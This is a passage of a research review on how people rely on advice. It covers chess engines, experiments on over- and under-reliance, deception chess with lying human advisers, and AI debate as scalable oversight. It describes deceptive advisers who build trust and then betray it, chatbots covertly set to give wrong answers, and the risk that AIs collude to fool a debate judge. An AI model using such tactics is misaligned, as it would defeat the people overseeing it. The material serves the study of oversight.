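The study also did not test whether anyone would take the advice, since the participants could not reject a move that was already on the board. In a normal game, a weak player might well refuse to give up a forced win for a theoretical draw, even if the draw was the better practical choice. Other experiments have tested whether players reject advice that is wrong.

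Imposing the move did help isolate the uncharted waters effect. Participants had no signal to rely on and no calculation to skip, so laziness can't explain why those rated under 2000 still scored worse after Stockfish's moves than after Valuemax's. A correct move can evidently leave people in a position they handle badly, which may also explain some of the decline that Poulidis and colleagues saw. How much is unclear, since they did not select their critical moments to make Stockfish's advice look bad.

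Another reason for caution is that participants played against the same network that had chosen the Valuemax moves. A move can score well because it suits the player or because the opponent is likely to respond badly to it, and the program had a perfect model of this opponent. The program's advantage would probably be smaller against human opponents, whose mistakes are harder to predict.

Among players rated 2000 to 2400, the predicted gap of at least 20 points did not appear at all. This group had only seven players, and so about 70 games for each kind of move, so the margin of error is roughly 17 points. A modest advantage for Valuemax could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the network predicted is unlikely. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the network underestimated how well strong players would follow up Stockfish's moves. An adviser that simplifies its advice can therefore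 make the opposite mistake and steer people away from good moves they could have handled.

Valuemax loses its lead over Stockfish when advice is frequent, and the limit is much lower for strong players. In simulated full games, Valuemax was still ahead for players rated 800 when it replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it was ahead only up to about one move in twenty, so a strong player who consults an engine more often than that may as well ask for the best move.

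### How often people can follow the engine

Marc Barthelemy tried to measure how often an engine's evaluation depends on moves that people would not find. For *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy took about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and followed the engine's main line for eight half-moves, four by each side. At each half-move, the study assumes that a player finds the best move with probability

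p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ is the difference in centipawns between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ measures how coarse the player's judgement is. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the next, a beginner finds it 62% of the time and an expert more than 99% of the time. The beginner then has about a 2% chance of finding all eight half-moves, compared with 8% for an intermediate player and 95% for an expert.

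The study converts this chance into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of following the whole line, so 4 bits means a chance of 1 in 16. Barthelemy treats this as about the limit of what people can manage. Beginners averaged between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game, or a chance between 1 in 64 and 1 in 128. Experts were often below 4 bits, but had more trouble when the evaluation was within a pawn of equality, as it was in about 64% of positions.

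No beginners took part in the study. These figures come from a formula, which is a doubtful guide to whether advice is usable. If the two best moves are equally good at every step, the formula gives a player a 1 in 256 chance of following the engine's exact line. The study treats this as the hardest possible case, even though the player loses nothing by choosing the other move. If one move is 300 centipawns better than the rest, the formula gives a beginner a 95% chance of finding it, which is reasonable for an obvious recapture but far too optimistic for a quiet move that happens to be the only defence. The study is good evidence that most people can't reproduce an engine's line, but much weaker evidence that they can't get the result the engine predicts.

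Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluates as within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Lichess players reached them 16.1 million times in October 2025. After allowing for the players' ratings, Park found that results typically favoured one side by about 2 percentage points, and that the side with the worse results spent longer thinking.

To check that this was more than chance, Park divided the accounts into two groups and used the imbalances in one group to predict those in the other. A slope of 1 would mean that the imbalances carried over in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that there was no relationship. The slope was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 for the most popular positions, where the measurements are most precise. The pattern also appeared in games from June 2026.

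An evaluation of zero therefore doesn't guarantee an even game between people, although the typical imbalance is small. The cause of the imbalance is less certain because players choose their openings. A line might score well for Black because it is easier for Black to play, or because the people who choose it as Black know it unusually well. Park plans a randomised experiment that could distinguish these explanations by assigning players to both sides of the same positions.

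## Experiments on telling good advice from bad

When an adviser is sometimes wrong, people can follow bad advice, which is called over-reliance, or reject good advice, which is called under-reliance. Becoming more or less trusting reduces one mistake but increases the other. Someone who follows 90% of advice regardless of its quality rejects only 10% of the good advice but accepts 90% of the bad. If they follow only 40%, they accept less bad advice but reject 60% of the good. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, they have to follow good advice more often than bad, and the difference between those two rates measures how well they can tell good advice from bad.

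Several experiments have tested this with advisers that are sometimes wrong but do not learn how to fool people.

### Tournament players and a master's opinion

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested 102 tournament players in Lebanon. Each player judged 20 positions from past games by choosing one of four evaluations, with White or Black ahead by either 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. Engine analysis supplied the right answers. Players had eight minutes to judge ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. They did this twice, with a different adviser each time. Afterwards, the researchers picked one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid $10 in vouchers if it was right.

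One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, higher than any participant, who judged 75% of the positions correctly. The other was an unrated casual player who judged 15% correctly, worse than guessing. The researchers told 54 players which adviser they had. The other 48 knew only that they were equally likely to have either one.

This is what players did when the adviser's answer differed from theirs:

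| Players | Adviser | Kept their own answer | Switched to the adviser's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | Master | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Weaker half | Casual player | 78.8% | 14.0% |
| Weaker half | Unknown | 64.3% | 27.3% |
| Stronger half | Master | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Stronger half | Casual player | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Stronger half | Unknown | 79.7% | 15.3% |

Even players who knew they were reading a master's opinion kept their own about half the time. By a rough calculation, they would usually have done better to switch. The weaker players were right on 32.9% of positions before they saw the master's answers. If their mistakes were unrelated to the master's, and they chose among the wrong answers at random, then in a disagreement the master would be right 72% of the time and the player 12%. For the stronger players, who started at 41.2%, the figures would be 69% and 16%.

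The master's advice raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points in both groups, to 42.5% for the weaker players and 50.8% for the stronger ones. Bouacida and colleagues compared this with the simple rule of following any adviser who is more likely to be right than you are. Relative to that rule, keeping their own view lowered the weaker players' accuracy by 30.0 points and the stronger players' by 22.0.

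Those two figures probably overstate the loss. For players who did not know who was advising them, they count only the rounds in which the adviser was the master. The same rule would often have led these players to follow the casual player too, and the figures leave out what they would have lost by doing so. Among players who knew they had the master, the loss was 27.7 points for the weaker half and 21.1 for the stronger half. Both are still large, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

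The players who did not know who was advising them provide the best test of whether people can judge advice on its merits, and they apparently could not. After allowing for how far off a player's first answer was, they were about 2 percentage points less likely to keep that answer when the hidden adviser was the master than when it was the casual player, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Among players who knew the adviser's identity, the difference was about 19 points. Players were responding to the adviser's reputation and could tell little about the quality of the advice from the answers themselves.

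The advice was hard to judge because the answers were numbers without reasons, and players had an average of 24 seconds to reconsider each position. Looking for an adviser who often agreed with them would not have helped much. Among stronger players who knew their adviser, initial answers matched the master's on 42% of positions and the casual player's on 27%, a difference of one or two positions in ten.

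It is unclear why players were so reluctant to take advice they knew was good. Bouacida and colleagues suggest that the players were overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or had become attached to answers they had worked for. A questionnaire about the desire for control did not predict which players kept their answers. The researchers used human advisers because chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since Deep Blue. The same players might have been much more willing to take advice from an engine.

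### Assistants that never give the best move

A small experiment with computer advisers found more over-reliance. Emmen (2015), in *Checkmate! The willingness to accept computer aid*, gave six chess puzzles to 29 people who knew the rules, with a €25 prize for the best score. The goal was to checkmate in as few moves as possible. Participants solved two puzzles without help. In two others, a computer assistant suggested a move beside the board. In the remaining two, participants could let the assistant move for them, but could not see its choice until it was final. The assistants always chose a decent move but not the best one, so anyone who relied on them failed the puzzle.

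Participants played the displayed suggestion in 34 of 58 cases (59%), but handed the decision over in only 15 of 58 (26%). They seem much more willing to accept a move they could look at first. Emmen suggests that seeing the move made them feel in control, although they did not evaluate it properly. If so, letting people inspect advice before acting on it may do more to reassure them than to protect them from bad advice.

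Inspecting the suggestion seems to have helped more when its flaw was easier to see. When the puzzle was a checkmate in one move, 11 of 29 participants played the suggestion, and several others said they rejected it because it would lose their queen. When the checkmate took two moves, 23 of 29 played it. One of them said the suggestion "stopped me from considering other options". Yet 20 of the 29 said afterwards that they preferred no assistance.

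The 59% probably overstates reliance, because Emmen counted everyone who played the suggested move, including people who might have chosen it anyway, as one participant said they would have. Participants found the best move in 35 of 58 attempts without an assistant and in 13 of 58 with a displayed suggestion, but the puzzles were different, which may explain part of the gap.

### What explanations add

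Advice that comes with a reason should be easier to judge, if the reason is informative. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with online workers who solved chess puzzles about two basic tactics, the fork and the pin. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

Everyone practised on up to ten puzzles, and the program showed them the best move when they went wrong. One group got no explanation. A second got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved up to five test puzzles without help. The score for each attempt combined accuracy and speed:

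score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Each puzzle needed two correct moves. The test scores were equivalent to someone making no mistakes and taking about 41 seconds with no explanation, 48 with an empty one and 30 with a useful one. Scores were significantly better with useful explanations than with empty ones, but not significantly better than with none. Shymanski and colleagues dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of errors, which makes even the significant result less reliable.

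Participants did not seem to notice which explanations had helped them. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the program or how well they thought it explained its moves. With only about 30 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the group with useful explanations rated the program slightly lower on how well it explained its moves, so asking people whether an explanation helped looks like a poor way to find out.

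A useful explanation of this kind also gives people something to check. Anyone can look at the board and see whether the pawn attacks both the king and the rook, whereas "most advantageous" only repeats the recommendation. Because every recommended move was correct, the experiment measured how much people learned from good advice. It did not test whether they check explanations this way, or whether they have the different skill needed to reject bad advice.

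### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The same distinction matters for a much more ambitious attempt to explain a chess program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero analyses a position, its neural network produces a long list of internal numbers. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines that it had considered and rated as worse. They then searched for a simple pattern in the numbers, written *v*, that was stronger along the preferred line at every step:

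v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the internal numbers for the better and the worse line after *t* moves. The researchers wanted *v* to use as few of these numbers as possible, so that it would capture a single idea. They treated each such *v* as a candidate concept.

Many candidate concepts could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if studying example positions helped another AI program learn to play similar ones, and only if the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

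In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

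Four grandmasters tried to solve positions like this one, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some examples, and then tried again. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four improved, but Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Some of the improvement could also have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle.

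The result suggests that people can learn from a superhuman program, but a player who has learned a concept cannot necessarily check a recommendation. The experiment counted a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had misjudged a position, a grandmaster who had learned its concepts would have been more likely to make the same mistake, and the experiment would have counted that mistake as correct.

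Knowing a concept can still help a player check a move, because they know what to look for. A grandmaster who knows the idea behind the queen's retreat is less likely to dismiss it as a blunder, but still has to verify that it works in this position. A fork is easier to check because seeing the idea is almost the same as verifying it.

### Chatbots that are wrong half the time

Over-reliance is easier to find outside chess, even when people could check an answer in a few seconds. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people on questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

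In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult an AI chatbot. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. Participants opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

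People were right 45.8% of the time on their own, 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include questions on which people did not open the chat. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half its answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

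The 79.8% follow rate for faulty advice makes people look more gullible than they were, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Comparing the accuracy of people who had the chatbot with that of people who did not gives better evidence of harm. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, which is serious but far less than the follow rate suggests.

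Following the chatbot was not a bad policy on average. When half of its answers were right, people who had the chatbot scored about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. The earlier break-even formula, *l* / (*g* + *l*), gives how often the chatbot had to be right for access to help, with *g* and *l* now measured in accuracy.

| Experiment | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
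|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without payment or feedback. But payment and feedback also made people better at answering alone, so faulty advice still lowered their scores by about 19 points. An assistant that was right half the time no longer helped them. The break-even figures for this experiment are rough because each person answered only one question alone.

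The second experiment limited people to 30 seconds per question, which is closer to playing chess with a clock running. Their accuracy fell, but their ability to tell good advice from bad did not clearly change. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when the chatbot's advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

People who have more opportunity to check advice may still fail to tell good from bad. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and three of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

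Most of the 199 participants did the same thing for every question, with 82 always visiting ordinary websites and 63 never doing so. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The reverse was true of people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore both occurred with the same questions and the same adviser.

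Visiting more websites was not associated with higher accuracy. One reason may be that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results conflict, and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's error. Someone who checked could easily find a page with the same mistake, much as a second chess engine can misjudge the same positions as the first. People may also have searched more when they were already struggling. Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy overall, but the association was not significant when the first chatbot was wrong.

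Half the participants got a version of the chatbot that added friendly phrases and emojis to the same answers. They agreed with its wrong answers significantly more than the other half did.

### Why people trust both too little and too much

Bouacida and colleagues found mostly under-reliance and Shaw and Nave mostly over-reliance, but their experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Advisees | Adviser | Own answer first? | Reward |
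|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouacida and colleagues | Tournament players | Human, sometimes of unknown strength | Yes | $10 for one answer in 40 |
| Emmen | People who knew the rules of chess | Computer | No | €25 for the best player |
| Shaw and Nave | Lab and online participants | AI chatbot | No | None, or $0.20 and a lottery ticket per right answer |
| Yazan and colleagues | Online participants | AI chatbot | No | £0.10 per question |

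Part of the contrast arises because the researchers measured reliance differently. Bouacida and colleagues counted only cases in which the player had already given a different answer, whereas Shaw and Nave counted everyone who consulted the chatbot and ended up with its answer. A fairer comparison is how much good advice closed the gap between people's own accuracy and the adviser's. The master's advice closed 23% to 28% of the gap for the chess players, and a correct chatbot closed 46% of it for the people who used it. The difference is still large, but much smaller than the difference in follow rates.

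Stakes are unlikely to explain the rest, because a $10 prize for one answer in 40 averages 25 cents per answer, about the same as the payment in the third chatbot experiment.

Skill probably matters more. Tournament players have spent years forming opinions about chess positions, while few people have an opinion on a trick question before they read it. The chess experiments are consistent with this. In Emmen's harder puzzles, people who rated themselves as better players used the assistants less. In Lebanon, stronger players were more likely to keep their own answers, including when they knew the adviser was a master.

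Whether people answer before they see the advice may matter just as much. The players in Lebanon had already written down an answer, so accepting the advice meant admitting a mistake, whereas the chatbot users could read its answer before they had one of their own. Asking the human advisees in Miller and colleagues' proposed experiment to pick a move before they read the oracle's message might therefore make them more reluctant to change it. Bouacida and colleagues caution that earlier research does not settle whether answering first makes people take more advice or less.

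The adviser's identity also affects how much people trust it, and they may judge an unfamiliar adviser by results that are weak evidence of its quality. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had eight club players share the choice of moves with Maia, set to play like a person rated 1500, without telling them how strong it was. The five who won gave it an average trust score of 3.53 out of 6, and the three who drew gave it 1.77. All eight had the same partner at the same strength, though with so few players the difference in trust could be chance.

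These differences help explain why people are too trusting in one setting and too stubborn in another, but they do not make people better at telling which piece of advice is wrong. The chess players with an unknown adviser could not tell good advice from bad, and the chatbot users were only slightly able to. In the third chatbot experiment, people without payment or feedback followed correct advice just 8 percentage points more often than faulty advice.

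Payment and feedback together widened that gap to 35 points, by far the most encouraging result in these experiments. Shaw and Nave did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Payment is easy to arrange, but feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and nobody knows it for many of the questions people would ask an oracle.

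## Games with advisers who lie, and debate as a remedy

The bad advisers in those experiments were weak players, or programs with errors built in. None of them tailored their lies to the person they were advising, as a hostile oracle would. In 2023, a few forum users played two games of chess with human advisers who did. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested the experiment as a test of whether people could get help with AI safety from AIs they can't trust.

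### One honest adviser and two liars

In each game, the advisee discussed the moves with three stronger players in an online chat. One wanted the advisee to win, and the other two wanted the advisee to lose. The opponent was a version of the chess program Komodo, chosen to be beatable.

The organiser, Zane, was the honest adviser in the first game. According to *Deception Chess*, the advisee, Alex, had a strength of very roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, the advisers were around 1500 to 1600, and the opponent, Komodo, was probably 1200 to 1300. Alex won with the advisers' help, but would probably have lost alone against an opponent about 400 points stronger.

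Alex did not work out who was lying, and at the end thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was honest. Aphyer had planned to build trust with almost entirely good advice and betray it later. This strategy makes a good record useless as evidence of honesty, and it failed only because Komodo collapsed before the betrayal. The other liar was more aggressive and did more damage, including talking Alex into the first serious mistake of the game.

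Aphyer's main attempt at sabotage backfired. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended advancing the queen to d5. Aphyer thought this was clearly the best move, so to prevent it he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped there and suggested that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex chose a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer had saved Alex from a blunder and gained trust. As Zane pointed out, a hostile AI is unlikely to make the kind of mistake Aphyer made.

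Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. Alex treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and otherwise avoided positions that looked risky. This caution led Alex to reject some good advice. Late in the game, Zane suggested a pawn push that led to a simple winning ending, but nobody trusted it because it looked like a sacrifice. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should keep quiet about good moves that look suspicious.

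Suspicion also hurt the AI chess teams that Le Mercier and colleagues studied, where a warning about a possible liar wiped out most of an honest team's advantage. Replacing a good teammate with a weak but honest player did much less harm than replacing it with a liar.

The advisee in the second game was a beginner, and the advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The beginner had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers suggested. On move 22, one of the liars recommended taking a rook with the knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was running short and the beginner took the rook immediately. White captured Black's queen on the next move and gave checkmate on move 34.

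Afterwards, the beginner was sure that the player who had recommended the capture was a liar, presumably in part because of losing the queen. The beginner had not realised that there were two liars, but then identified the other with 90% confidence. Both answers were correct, although the beginner had lost the game, whereas Alex had won while trusting a liar. Evidently, a player can be good at choosing moves and bad at spotting liars, or the reverse.

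### What two games can show

Zane thought the notation problems and short time limit made the second game a worse model of people taking advice from AI. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AIs for unfamiliar technical work will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should anticipate their basic errors. The commenter added that if an honest adviser can't even propose a break to explain the notation without arousing suspicion, that is worth knowing too. Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the moves would lose even with three honest advisers.

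They were partly arguing about different questions. A test of whether a confused person makes good decisions with a mix of honest and lying advisers should include the confusion. Measuring how much harm the liars did would also require the same beginner to play with three honest advisers. Nobody played that comparison game, and Zane never organised a third game.

One win in two games is compatible with almost any success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the advisee's skill, the advisers' strength and the opponent, so they cannot show which of these mattered. Zane did notice a worrying difference in the discussions. With the beginner, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They fell back on general strategic ideas, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good moves.

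### Two written debates

Full games are an inefficient test of lying, because a liar may tell the truth on most moves and deceive only at a few critical ones. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, therefore gave forum readers arguments about two individual positions and asked them to choose a move in each. Willis wrote the arguments for all the AIs, both honest and deceptive.

In the first position, the AIs disagreed about whether Black should exchange queens at once or move the queen to c5. Moving to c5 was better, but three of the five readers who gave an answer preferred the exchange. The strongest reader, rated 2100 on the US scale, was among them and dismissed the honest AI's main objection to the exchange as "total nonsense". Another of the three first sided with the honest AI, then switched because its analysis was too long to check. Of the two who were right, one distrusted the deceptive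 AI for ignoring obvious replies, and the other thought c5 looked like a move a computer had found. Willis admitted the two moves were close in strength, which made this a hard test.

In the second position, readers could question both AIs. One honestly recommended a pawn move that left White about two pawns ahead, and the other recommended a move that left White about two pawns behind. A reader rated around 1450 on Chess.com asked detailed questions and tried a bluff, but still chose the losing move with 75% confidence. Afterwards, the reader used an engine to follow the refutation for six moves and still could not see why Black was winning.

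The reader had never asked the honest AI about the capture that refuted the bad move. The honest AI could not raise it unprompted, because Willis's rules allowed each AI only to answer questions it was asked, not to respond to the other AI. An adviser free to attack the other's claims might have brought up the capture immediately.

### Why one line can settle a claim about the whole tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method built on such attacks. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one made the most useful true statements. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting.

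Suppose Alice claims that a quiet chess move wins by force. With about 20 choices at each turn and 40 more moves by each side, the game could continue in around 10^104 ways. Bob plays the reply he thinks is strongest, Alice answers, and they continue until the game ends. If Alice is right, she has a winning answer to everything Bob tries; otherwise, at least one reply refutes her, and Bob can choose it. The judge only needs to know the rules and follow one line of 80 moves.

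The same reasoning works for a sum too long to check. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds, a single number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime.

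In logical notation, Alice wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob's reply x₁, she has an answer x₂, and so on until the judge H accepts her claim about the question *q*. Irving and colleagues show that a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take impossibly long.

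The proof assumes optimal play, so Bob always finds any flaw. If he can't tell which half of Alice's sum is wrong, he may challenge the correct half and lose. In chess, a strong liar could win the game against a weaker honest debater, and the judge would believe the liar. The debaters must also be real opponents, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced AIs might work together to deceive the judge.

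Even a perfect debate over a chess move would establish only how good the move is if both sides then play perfectly, which is not always what a weak player needs to know. Few practical questions also have rules and a final score, as chess does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two-player games as debates about who wins, but acknowledges that only a small number of problems naturally take that form.

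### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by breaking a false claim into many difficult subclaims, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it had already appeared in practice. An earlier fix, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), ensures that the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. But it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

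In prover-estimator debate, Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob's job changes to estimating the probability that each one is true. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither she nor Bob can find it, Bob wins, because he can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims and she can't reliably show that any of those estimates is wrong.

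This also allows Bob to defeat some true claims. An argument that depends on all of a hundred steps will fail if Bob slightly doubts each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An honest Bob can still defeat false claims on average, so when the method errs, it tends to reject good advice. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision fixed it.

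*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved the guarantee so that it holds for each question and not just on average. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. After 11 independent tries, the chance that he has caught her is over 95%.

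If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie can change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In this protocol, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

Chess tactics are a bad fit for this guarantee. A forced win has to work against every reply, so one good defence refutes it, which makes Alice's argument as sensitive as it could be. If Black has 20 legal replies, a Bob who picks at random may have only a 1 in 20 chance of finding the right one. A debate about such a move still works if Bob is strong enough to see the refutation, but then the judge is relying on Bob's skill rather than on the guarantee.

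Theoretical results on the judge's workload are more encouraging. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the amount of a debate the judge must inspect can grow with just the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed amount of work. But the judge still has to get the last step right, and experiments are needed to show whether people do.

### Experiments with weaker judges

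The early experiments gave debaters an advantage over judges by hiding information from the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters a long story and asked judges who couldn't read it to choose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

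| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single adviser more persuasive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had found the same pattern with human judges when skilled people replaced weak AIs as debaters and advisers.

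A genuine quotation gives the judge something to check, but chess has no hidden text. The judge sees the same board as the debaters but understands it less well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weaker AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden and found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. This baseline is fairer than an adviser told to lie half the time, though a hostile oracle might well argue for wrong answers. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal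 weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Solver and judge | Solver's success alone | Judge's success alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |

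The size of the skill gap doesn't explain these results. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but debate clearly helped only one of them, and it helped both pairs with the largest gaps. In the two failures, the critics were no better than the judges at recognising a wrong solution, and the judges tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. That plausibly explains why debate failed, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

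Debate has helped people even when nothing was hidden. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on obscure scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The improvement from debate is real but modest, since the two groups ended only about 9 points apart and guessing would give 50%.

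The same debates produced mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but none of the three small open models improved significantly, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the skill gap is largest for the people and the small models, but of these two groups, debate helped only the people.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two advisers settle their differences step by step instead of attacking each other. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, and stronger judges did about 3% worse. Cooperation may be easier for a weak judge to follow, but it is less reassuring if both advisers could be lying.

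In most of these debates, the AI that defended a false answer did so because the researchers told it to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. An AI with its own reasons to lie might choose better moments to do it, as Aphyer tried to.

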